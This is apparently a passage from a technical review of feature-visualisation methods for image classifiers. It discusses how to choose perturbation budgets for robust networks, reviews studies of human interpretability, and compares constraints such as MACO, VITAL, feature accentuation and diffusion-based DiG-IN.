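Suppose two neurons each have a natural maximum 3 above their output on gray, and their gradients at gray have lengths of 0.3 and 0.05. They would reach that maximum at distances of about 10 and 60 from gray. A budget of 30 would therefore drive the first neuron to three times its natural rise and the second to only half. This is only a first estimate because the gradient changes as the image moves away from gray, but it requires just one gradient per neuron and one pass over a set of photographs.

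The right budget also depends on how the network was trained. McNeal and Ratan Murty plotted the change in a predicted brain response against ε for each of their networks. The standard networks were already highly sensitive at ε = 1, the smallest budget tested. The robust networks shared a design but differed in how strongly they had been adversarially trained, so a budget that suits one robust ResNet-50 may be wrong for another.

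Boreiko and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10, each at a different L2 radius from 0.1 to 1, and made counterfactuals with all of them at an L2 budget of 2.5. By eye, a training radius of 0.1 was too small, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar pictures, and a radius of 1 produced more artefacts. The network trained at 0.1 also had the worst score on a numerical measure of realism, but the other four scored about the same. Because the budget was fixed, we cannot tell whether the network trained at a radius of 1 was worse or needed a different budget.

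### Scaling the budget with image size

The typical change per pixel value is ε/√n, where n is the number of values. To keep it constant, ε must grow in proportion to √n, and therefore to the length of the image's side. For example, making each side of an image k times as long repeats every value k² times. The sum of squared changes is then k² times as large, and its square root, the L2 distance, is k times as large.

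| Image side (pixels) | Pixel values | ε equivalent to 30 at 224 pixels | Farthest possible distance from gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 4.3 | 28 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 30 | 194 |
| 299 | 268,203 | 40 | 259 |
| 512 | 786,432 | 69 | 443 |

The budget is about 15% of the farthest distance in every row. If papers reported this percentage, or ε/√n, readers could compare budgets across image sizes. The rule depends on the norm. An L∞ budget stays the same at every size, while an L1 budget must grow in proportion to n.

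Some published radii fit the rule. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses L2 training radii of 0.25 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 1.75 and 3.5 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The ImageNet radii are seven times as large as the CIFAR-10 radii, and the sides of the images are usually seven times as long, at 224 pixels compared with 32.

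The budgets that Boreiko and colleagues used for counterfactuals grew more slowly. Their L2 budget rose from 2.5 on CIFAR-10 to 12 on ImageNet, a factor of 4.8. Their L1.5 budget, which should scale with n to the power 2/3, rose from 6 to 50, a factor of 8.3, whereas the rule gives 13.4. Their changes were therefore smaller per pixel value on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they report that these budgets worked well for most images.

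Scaling the budget with image size can also be the wrong choice. The detectors in a convolutional network cover a fixed number of pixels, so a pattern that excites one stays the same size in a larger image and needs the same ε. Doubling the image side and the budget allows four copies of the pattern at the original contrast, which may encourage repetition. Scaling is more appropriate when the network has been trained on larger images and responds to larger objects.

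### Budgets in work on counterfactuals

A counterfactual search resembles activation maximisation starting from a photograph, but it maximises the probability of a chosen class instead of a neuron's output. Augustin and colleagues ran APGD for 500 steps and showed the results for L2 budgets from 0.5 to 3. On CIFAR-10, the altered images gained pointed ears when the target class was cat, wheels when it was car and antlers when it was deer. Features of the target class already appeared at a budget of 1, which is two to four times the training radius. The square-root rule would scale this budget to 7 for a 224 by 224 image.

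For ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues chose an L2 budget of 12, an L1.5 budget of 50 and an L1 budget of 400. They found that small changes were enough for some images, while others needed a larger budget because the target class had a very different colour or shape. They concluded that it is best to let the viewer change the budget interactively. As a substitute, they printed the same image at several budgets side by side.

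Neuhaus and colleagues took their robust network from this work, but set the L2 budget at 30 instead of 12. A plausible reason is that a counterfactual can reuse the shapes and lighting in a photograph, whereas a search from gray has to produce the whole image. The difference suggests that a budget chosen for one task may not suit another, even with the same network.

Boreiko and colleagues also asked 18 machine learning researchers to judge counterfactuals of 94 images. For each image, participants saw one counterfactual per norm and marked any that met each description.

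| Description | L1, ε = 400 | L1.5, ε = 50 | L2, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The L1.5 images did significantly better than the L2 images on realism and subtlety, and about equally well on meaningful features. But the study tested only one budget per norm, and the two budgets allow changes of different sizes. A change that uses the whole L1.5 budget of 50 on a 224 by 224 image can have an L2 length from about 7 to 19, depending on how concentrated it is. Some of the advantage in subtlety could therefore come from a smaller change. Repeating the study with two or three budgets per norm would separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the size of the change.

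### Rules for setting the budget

Researchers have used several rules, though mostly for tasks other than visualising one neuron from gray.

| Rule | What stays constant | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε | Distance allowed | Neuhaus and colleagues, for neural PCA components |
| Several budgets shown side by side | Nothing; the viewer compares | Augustin and colleagues and Boreiko and colleagues, for class probabilities |
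| Fixed effect, with ε free to vary | Change in the response | McNeal and Ratan Murty, for models of brain regions |
| Stop when the target exceeds every other neuron | The target's rank in its layer | Engstrom and colleagues, for adding features to photographs |
| Stop at a percentile of the natural range | Activation relative to photographs | A proposal |

A fixed ε is easy to report and repeat, and it makes thousands of images comparable in their distance from the starting image, though not in activation, because neurons differ in sensitivity. Showing images for several values of ε side by side avoids committing to one value and shows whether a pattern only gains contrast or changes into something else. But someone has to look at every panel, which multiplies the work when there are thousands of neurons.

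Raising ε until every network's response changes by the same amount makes the responses comparable, but not every picture will be readable. When McNeal and Ratan Murty did this, BLIP2, the least sensitive of the standard networks, reached the target with almost no visible change to the image.

Engstrom and colleagues describe their stopping rule as a heuristic. It compares raw outputs, so it depends on the scales of the other neurons. If the target never exceeds 0.8 on photographs but another neuron outputs 3 on the current image, the target has to reach nearly four times its natural maximum before the search stops. If the search starts from a gray image on which every neuron's output is near zero, it might stop after a step or two, before anything is visible. Dividing each neuron's output by its own natural maximum before comparing them would correct for scale, but the search could still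 stop too early from such an image.

The percentile rule uses the neuron's behaviour on photographs as its target. The researcher records the neuron's outputs on a large set of photographs, picks a percentile, and finds the smallest ε at which the optimised image reaches it. The best output attainable within a budget cannot fall as the budget grows, so the researcher can find this ε by repeatedly halving an interval. Starting from 0 to 194, eight halvings narrow it to less than 1. (A real search may miss the best image and produce small dips, so each budget needs a few runs.)

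In the closest precedent, Borowski and colleagues stopped optimising each image once its activation matched that of photographs, and hardly anything was visible in the results. They used an ordinary network, and a robust one may produce clearer images.

But even robust networks can respond strongly before a viewer can recognise the feature in the image. Augustin and colleagues started searches from images unrelated to any of the classes, and found that networks with ordinary adversarial training gave high confidence before strong features of the class had appeared. Also training the network to give low confidence near unrelated images reduced the problem. Plain gray is unrelated to any class too, so a search that starts from it may have the same problem, and a budget chosen by a percentile rule should also be checked for readability.

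### Tests with people

The best evidence on whether visualisations help people comes from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether people could use the visualisations to predict what a unit would do. The units were feature-map averages in Inception-V1, sampled from nine layers.

In each trial, a participant saw nine reference pictures for a unit and two copies of a photograph that activated it strongly. A 90 by 90 pixel square covered part of each copy. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

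Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different type of reference, and each worker completed 18 main trials. The two lead researchers also did the task with all five types. The margins below are two standard errors.

| Reference pictures | Crowd workers correct | Two researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
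| A mixture of both | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

Crowd workers scored about 7 points higher with optimised images than with no references (the abstract puts their score with optimised images at 68%), but no higher than with photographs. They scored 60% without references, which suggests that people can often guess which region matters, perhaps by assuming that the unit responds to the main object.

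In an earlier laboratory study by Borowski and colleagues, participants chose which of two different photographs activated a unit more, and natural reference images helped them more than optimised ones did. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with crowd workers on some of the same units and got the same main result.

The 2021 study varied the type of reference picture, not a perturbation budget. Borowski and colleagues had measured activations about ten times the natural level for optimised images, and the 2021 study made its images with the same method and network. Images that heavily over-activate a neuron can therefore be somewhat useful. We don't know whether images that activate it less would have been better, or whether the result would hold for a robust network.

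The design would work well for comparing budgets, with a different ε for each group instead of a different type of reference. It would need more data, however, because when each group's score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, the difference between two groups has a margin of about 5 points, and neighbouring budgets may well differ by less. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many trials, preferably spread over more units as well as more people.

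### A worked example

Suppose we want a budget for one penultimate neuron of a robust ResNet-50. All the numbers in this example are invented.

We run the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through the network and record the neuron's output on each. The 99th percentile is 1.2, the 99.9th is 2.4 and the maximum is 3.1. Each class has only 50 photographs in this set, or 0.1% of the total, while 500 photographs lie above the 99th percentile. If the neuron responds to one class, at least 450 of those 500 show something else, so the 99.9th percentile is a better guide to its response to that class. The photographs with the highest outputs all contain bird feeders.

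The output on gray is 0.1 and the gradient has a length of 0.05, so we first estimate the distance to the 99th percentile as 1.1/0.05 = 22. We choose budgets above and below 22, each double the last, and run APGD for 200 steps at each. We also measure how far each finished image is from gray, to check that the budget was what limited the distance.

To test readability, we show each image to 20 people who have not seen the photographs and ask what it depicts. Each person sees images made with only one budget, because someone who has seen a clear image of a feeder will recognise a faint one.

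| ε | Typical change (brightness levels) | Activation | Activation / natural maximum | People who name a feeder, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 24 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 48 | 32 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 96 | 63 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 12 |

By interpolation between the rows, the activation reaches the 99th percentile at ε ≈ 15, the 99.9th at about 28 and the maximum at about 35. Stopping at the 99th percentile would give an image in which many people still could not identify the feeder. Budgets from 24 to 35 give an image that most people can read while keeping the neuron within its natural range. The numbers are invented, so the fact that this range includes 30 is not evidence for that budget. Raising the budget to 48 over-activates the neuron and adds only two correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

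A second neuron might have the same natural range and equally readable pictures, but three times the activation at every budget. It would pass its natural maximum at ε ≈ 13. At ε = 24, the smallest budget in the table at which most people can read the picture, its activation would be 1.9 times that maximum. No budget satisfies both conditions for this neuron. It is sensible to use the smallest readable budget and print the ratio beside the picture, so that viewers know how far the activation is outside the natural range.

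To set a rule for a whole network, we could repeat the sweep on 50 randomly chosen neurons. We would then compare the best single ε with the best single percentile, and test whichever works better on 50 other neurons.

Researchers could also test the budget of 30 on the task for which Neuhaus and colleagues chose it. This would mean regenerating the component images for 100 ImageNet classes at budgets of 10, 30 and 100, selecting the ten most confident components per class at each budget, and giving each set to different labellers. At the original rate of 45 seconds per class, each labeller would need 75 minutes. Each budget would need several labellers to separate the effect of the budget from disagreement between labellers. If the lists of spurious features differed little across budgets, the exact budget would matter mainly for how the images look.

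## Constraints other than distance from the starting image

A perturbation budget cannot ensure that the change δ looks natural. Moving the entries of δ to random positions turns a faint bird feeder into static but leaves the L1, L2 and L∞ norms unchanged. Neuhaus and colleagues relied on a robust network to make the changes look natural, and visualising a standard network requires some other constraint.

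### Frequency content

We can build any image by adding waves, each a set of smooth light and dark stripes with its own width and direction. A wave's magnitude sets its contrast, and its phase sets where the stripes fall. Broad waves (low frequencies) form large areas of light and shade, while narrow ones (high frequencies) form fine detail. The Fourier transform F converts pixel values into magnitudes and phases, and its inverse F⁻¹ converts them back.

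Photographs have most of their contrast in the broad waves, whereas static has much more in the narrow ones. In 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert therefore searched over a list of wave coefficients z instead of over pixels. In the account by Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the image is

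x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z),

where s multiplies the low frequencies by larger numbers. The search can still reach any image, but it builds up broad shapes first. With plain gradient steps, a wave with twice the multiplier grows four times as fast, because s enters once in the gradient for z and again when z becomes an image.

Olah and colleagues combined this with random transformations. Each step shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, and the search maximises the neuron's average output over the altered versions. A one-pixel shift swaps light and dark in a pattern of one-pixel stripes, so the pattern's contributions to a weighted sum cancel on average. The same shift hardly changes a broad shape.

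These measures reduce noise, but they don't prevent over-activation. The images Borowski and colleagues made with this method activated their targets about ten times as strongly as photographs did. The method also works poorly on newer networks. Fel and colleagues averaged the spectra of visualisations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer (ViT), a design that processes an image as a grid of patches. High frequencies had far more energy than in ImageNet photographs, which was not the case for older networks such as VGG. The multipliers only slow the growth of high frequencies, so fine patterns can still build up if they keep raising the output.

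MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, removes this freedom. It fixes the magnitudes m at their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases p:

maximise E[a(τ(x))] over p, with x = F⁻¹(m ⊙ eⁱᵖ).

Here τ is a random transformation and E is the average over such transformations. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. They need only two transformations: a crop that covers a quarter of the image on average, and random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel value.

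A neuron that is a weighted sum helps show what MACO limits. Apart from constants, its output is a sum over all the waves,

Σ mₖ cₖ cos(pₖ − qₖ),

where cₖ and qₖ are the magnitude and phase of the neuron's weights for wave k. In a photograph, the cosines vary and many of the terms cancel. MACO can bring every cosine close to 1, so it can still over-activate the neuron. But mₖ is small for the narrow waves, so fine texture adds little even when its phases match perfectly.

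Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's L2 distance from a uniform image of the same average brightness, because the squared distance is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes. If we ignore pixel limits, MACO therefore sets a separate budget for each wave and forces the search to use all of it.

Fel and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on FlexiViT, another transformer, and the results fit this reasoning. The class output was 5.12 with the full method, 8.18 without the crops, and 11.7 without the crops or the noise. The Fourier method without transformations reached 12.4, so fixing the magnitudes barely lowered the output, while adding the crops and noise more than halved it. Without the corresponding outputs for photographs, we cannot tell which of these values exceed the natural range.

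The comparison with the Fourier method used 500 class visualisations from each of three standard networks. Each cell gives MACO's result first and the Fourier method's second.

| Measure | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the class, in the network's features (lower is better) | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
| FID, a comparison of feature statistics with those of photographs (lower is better) | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
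| Accuracy of six other classifiers on the images | 64–96% / 25–61% | 48–84% / 25–62% | 82–97% / 20–64% |

MACO did better on every measure, though its lead in FID was small. Fel and colleagues also gave 174 people a version of the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which a square covers part of a photograph. In a pilot, people with no reference images were right 83% of the time, because the square covering the less important part often fell on the background. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

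With MACO images, the odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times those with no images, or 2.0 times when a mask hid the areas that had changed least during the search. The Fourier images gave no significant benefit. The targets were class outputs such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so the study doesn't show that MACO helps with hidden neurons.

### Feature statistics

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, no longer maximise the neuron's output. They search for an image whose features have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a hidden neuron, the steps are:

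1. Cut training photographs into patches and keep the 50 that activate the neuron most, each from a different photograph.
2. Run these reference patches through the network. At several layers, record each channel's values (the outputs of one detector at every position), sort them, and average the sorted lists across patches.
3. Run the current image, which begins as random noise, through the network. In each channel, the position with the highest value gets the highest reference value as its target, the next highest gets the second, and so on.
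4. Adjust the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between values and targets, then return to step 3.

Suppose a channel has values of 0.1, 3.0, 0.4 and 2.5 at four positions, so its pattern appears twice, and the sorted reference values are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. The targets for the four positions are 0, 2.0, 0.2 and 0.5. Matching them weakens the stronger copy of the pattern somewhat and nearly removes the other. VITAL therefore discourages both repetition and extreme activations at every layer it matches. But sorting ignores position, just as an L2 norm does, which may be why the method struggles with objects whose parts need a particular arrangement, such as an ambulance.

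For hidden neurons, VITAL also multiplies each value by a relevance score, which estimates how much that value contributed to the target neuron. Without the scores, a picture for a neuron that detects animals' ears might include grass because grass is common in the reference patches.

Görgün and colleagues compared the finished images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 hidden neurons in a standard ResNet-50. A randomly chosen VITAL image activates its neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from that neuron's 50 about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. VITAL's activations are therefore typically close to the top of the natural range. However, Görgün and colleagues count higher activation as better, so over-activation would improve a method's score and could not be identified as a fault from that score.

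The low figures for MACO and the Fourier method are surprising, because Borowski and colleagues measured a tenfold overshoot. But Görgün and colleagues used a different network, and they ran both methods with MACO's small crops. With these crops, the search raised the neuron's output on enlarged fragments of the image, and this need not produce a high output on the whole image.

For class outputs, another check was how often the intended class was recognised by the ResNet-50 and by CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text descriptions. DeepInversion is an earlier method that matches simpler feature statistics and also maximises the class score.

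| Images | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Photographs that the ResNet-50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |

MACO's scores here are far below the 82% to 97% that other classifiers achieved on Fel and colleagues' ResNetV2 images. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and settings, so part of VITAL's lead may come from how Görgün and colleagues ran MACO.

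In a study of 58 people, participants rated VITAL images as more similar than MACO images to photographs that activate a neuron. This comparison favours VITAL, which uses such photographs as input. In a fairer task, people described a class image without knowing the class. The median similarity in meaning between the description and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. In a separate study, 42 people took the covered-square test on nine hidden neurons and scored 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method.

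VITAL gives readable pictures of standard networks, but much of their content comes from the reference photographs. For a class output, the usual version makes a picture whose features in earlier layers match those of 50 random photographs with that label. It doesn't use the weights that turn those features into a class score, so it would produce the same "hummingbird" picture for two networks with identical earlier layers, even if one relied on the bird and the other on the feeder.

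The references strongly affect the picture. In another experiment, Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set. CLIP's score fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while the ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9% of the images. Relevance scores give the target more influence. With them, the picture for "agaric", a mushroom, showed the cap but not the rest of the mushroom.

### Closeness to a photograph in feature space

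*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search that starts from a photograph x₀ and penalises distance in one of the network's early layers. If h(x) is the list of that layer's outputs, the search maximises

a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

with the same random crop and noise τ applied to both images. It also uses the Fourier parameterisation. The formula resembles a penalty on pixel distance, but it favours different changes. In a standard Inception-V1, a pixel penalty gave faint patterns spread across the whole image, while a penalty at an early layer exaggerated details already in the photograph. At a deep layer, the penalty allowed obvious distortions.

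The paper suggests that edge detectors in the early layers amplify faint patterns. The earlier example of a neuron with weights u + 10v, where u looks like part of an object and v is a fine texture, shows why this helps. Suppose the early layer leaves u unchanged but amplifies v tenfold. A unit of v then raises the neuron's output ten times as much as a unit of u, but adds a hundred times as much to the squared feature distance. The best change within a limit on feature distance therefore contains ten times as much u as v, whereas the best change within a limit on pixel distance contains ten times as much v as u.

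The penalty also makes the network process the image more like a natural one. *Feature Accentuation* uses a version of the test by Geirhos and colleagues and reports that, at moderate values of λ, the activations of altered images correlated more closely with those of class photographs than the photographs' activations did with one another. The correlation was much lower for conventional visualisations. It doesn't measure how strongly the target responds, so the target's activation could still exceed its natural range.

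A search that starts from a photograph can still produce a pattern that the photograph did not contain. For example, raising the "school bus" output on a photograph of an iguana changed the image substantially, even though the original photograph had strongly suppressed that output. The paper therefore recommends a mask that shows the change only in areas of the original photograph that mattered to the target.

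People asked to predict which of two images would activate a feature were right 58.4% of the time after seeing accentuated images, 55.9% after seeing highly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 5 points on each score.

### Image generators

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over codes instead of pixels:

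maximise a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ over y,

where G is the generator and y is the code. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the outputs of a late layer in CaffeNet. The search kept each entry of the code between 0 and three standard deviations, based on the codes of real photographs. This is also a kind of budget, but it applies to the code, so a small change in the code can alter many pixels together.

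The generator suppressed noise in standard networks, though the pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's. It put no direct limit on the neuron's output. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its picture was, although they judged the pictures by eye. This suggests that a high activation does not necessarily spoil a picture when the generator already excludes most unnatural images.

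*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in stages, guided by a text prompt. The method calculates the gradient of the neuron's output with respect to the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt used at each stage, then adjusts both to increase the output. It works with any classifier that allows this gradient to be calculated, and neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs further training.

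The search needs a sensible first prompt. For each neuron, an automatic image-description system takes the training photographs that activate the neuron most and lists the objects in them. The diffusion model then generates pictures of each object, and the search starts from the object whose pictures activate the neuron most on average.

DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph and raise or lower a neuron's activation while penalising changes to the main object. Augustin and colleagues compared the results with Singla and Feizi's feature attacks for two neurons labelled spurious. Raising the "fiddler crab" neuron with DiG-IN added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. The same happened with dry grass for the "prairie chicken" neuron. The feature attacks reached higher activations but showed mostly artificial patterns, and Augustin and colleagues call them "too extreme".

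The feature attacks also mostly reduced the network's confidence in the class associated with the neuron. This suggests a problem without relying on a viewer's judgement, since raising a neuron that counts as evidence for a class should raise the class score, unless the attack also changes other neurons in ways that outweigh the effect. However, the main comparison showed only two neurons, and the three researchers were also among those who made the original claim about over-activation. The feature attack also lacked a natural-image constraint, which could explain both the network's outputs and the artificial look of the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of high activation.

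### Limits on other neurons

Gaziv and colleagues limited the side effects of a search instead of how far the image moved. Their robust network simulated about ten recording sites in a macaque's visual cortex. They split the change in simulated activity into a part along the intended direction and a part perpendicular to it. The search increased the intended part and heavily penalised the perpendicular part whenever its size, adjusted for the number of sites, exceeded a budget of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations of normal activity. When the target was a single site, the budget allowed the others to change by roughly 5% to 25% of their normal range.

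Some sites tend to respond together, so a budget of zero ruled out any effective change to the image. In the macaques themselves, the intended effect averaged 2.6 times the unintended effect.

For visualisation, such a cap could address the hartebeest and impala problem, where raising one class output also raises another. It would not stop the target from over-activating. Gaziv and colleagues deliberately gave the search an unreachable goal of 1,000 standard deviations, and two of the three example sites described earlier exceeded their natural range. The cap would also not prevent noise in a standard network, since an invisible texture could raise the target while barely affecting the other neurons.

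### How much of the picture comes from the constraint

Fel and colleagues object to learned generators because a viewer cannot tell what in the image comes from the generator and what comes from the network under study. We can estimate the size of this problem for each constraint by considering what the method would produce if the search ignored the neuron.

| Constraint | Image without the neuron's influence |
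|---|---|
| Perturbation budget around gray | Plain gray |
| MACO | Cloud-like texture with no objects |
| VITAL, for a class output | Essentially the same picture |
| Feature accentuation or a cap on other neurons | The starting photograph |
| Deep generator | Whatever the generator draws from the starting code |
| DiG-IN | A realistic picture of the object in the prompt |

Any object in a MACO image must therefore come from the search, whereas a generator may add objects itself. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which mowers often stand on grass, so it might have added the grass itself. This is a serious weakness when the purpose is to find spurious features.

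Nguyen and colleagues tested their generator's influence on the pictures by training three new networks on a mixture of ordinary and altered photographs. For the altered photographs, they rearranged the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another and blurred the images for the third. The same generator then produced pictures of cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects for the altered classes. The generator therefore doesn't force every picture to have a natural layout and natural colours. But the experiment doesn't settle the case of the grass, because there the generator and the classifier could have learned the same association from the same photographs.

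Pairs of images provide better evidence. When DiG-IN raises and lowers a neuron's activation from the same photograph, anything the diffusion model adds by itself should appear in both results, so a feature that appears in only one, such as sand, depends on the neuron. Augustin and colleagues also compared four neurons that all respond to some kind of water. Each responded strongly to the images made for it but not to those made for the other three, so the differences between the images reflect differences between the neurons.

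A constraint can also hide from the picture something the neuron responds to. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for example to show a spurious feature. For the neuron with weights u + 10v, a constraint that makes the picture readable does so by hiding v, even though v contributes to the neuron's output on photographs.
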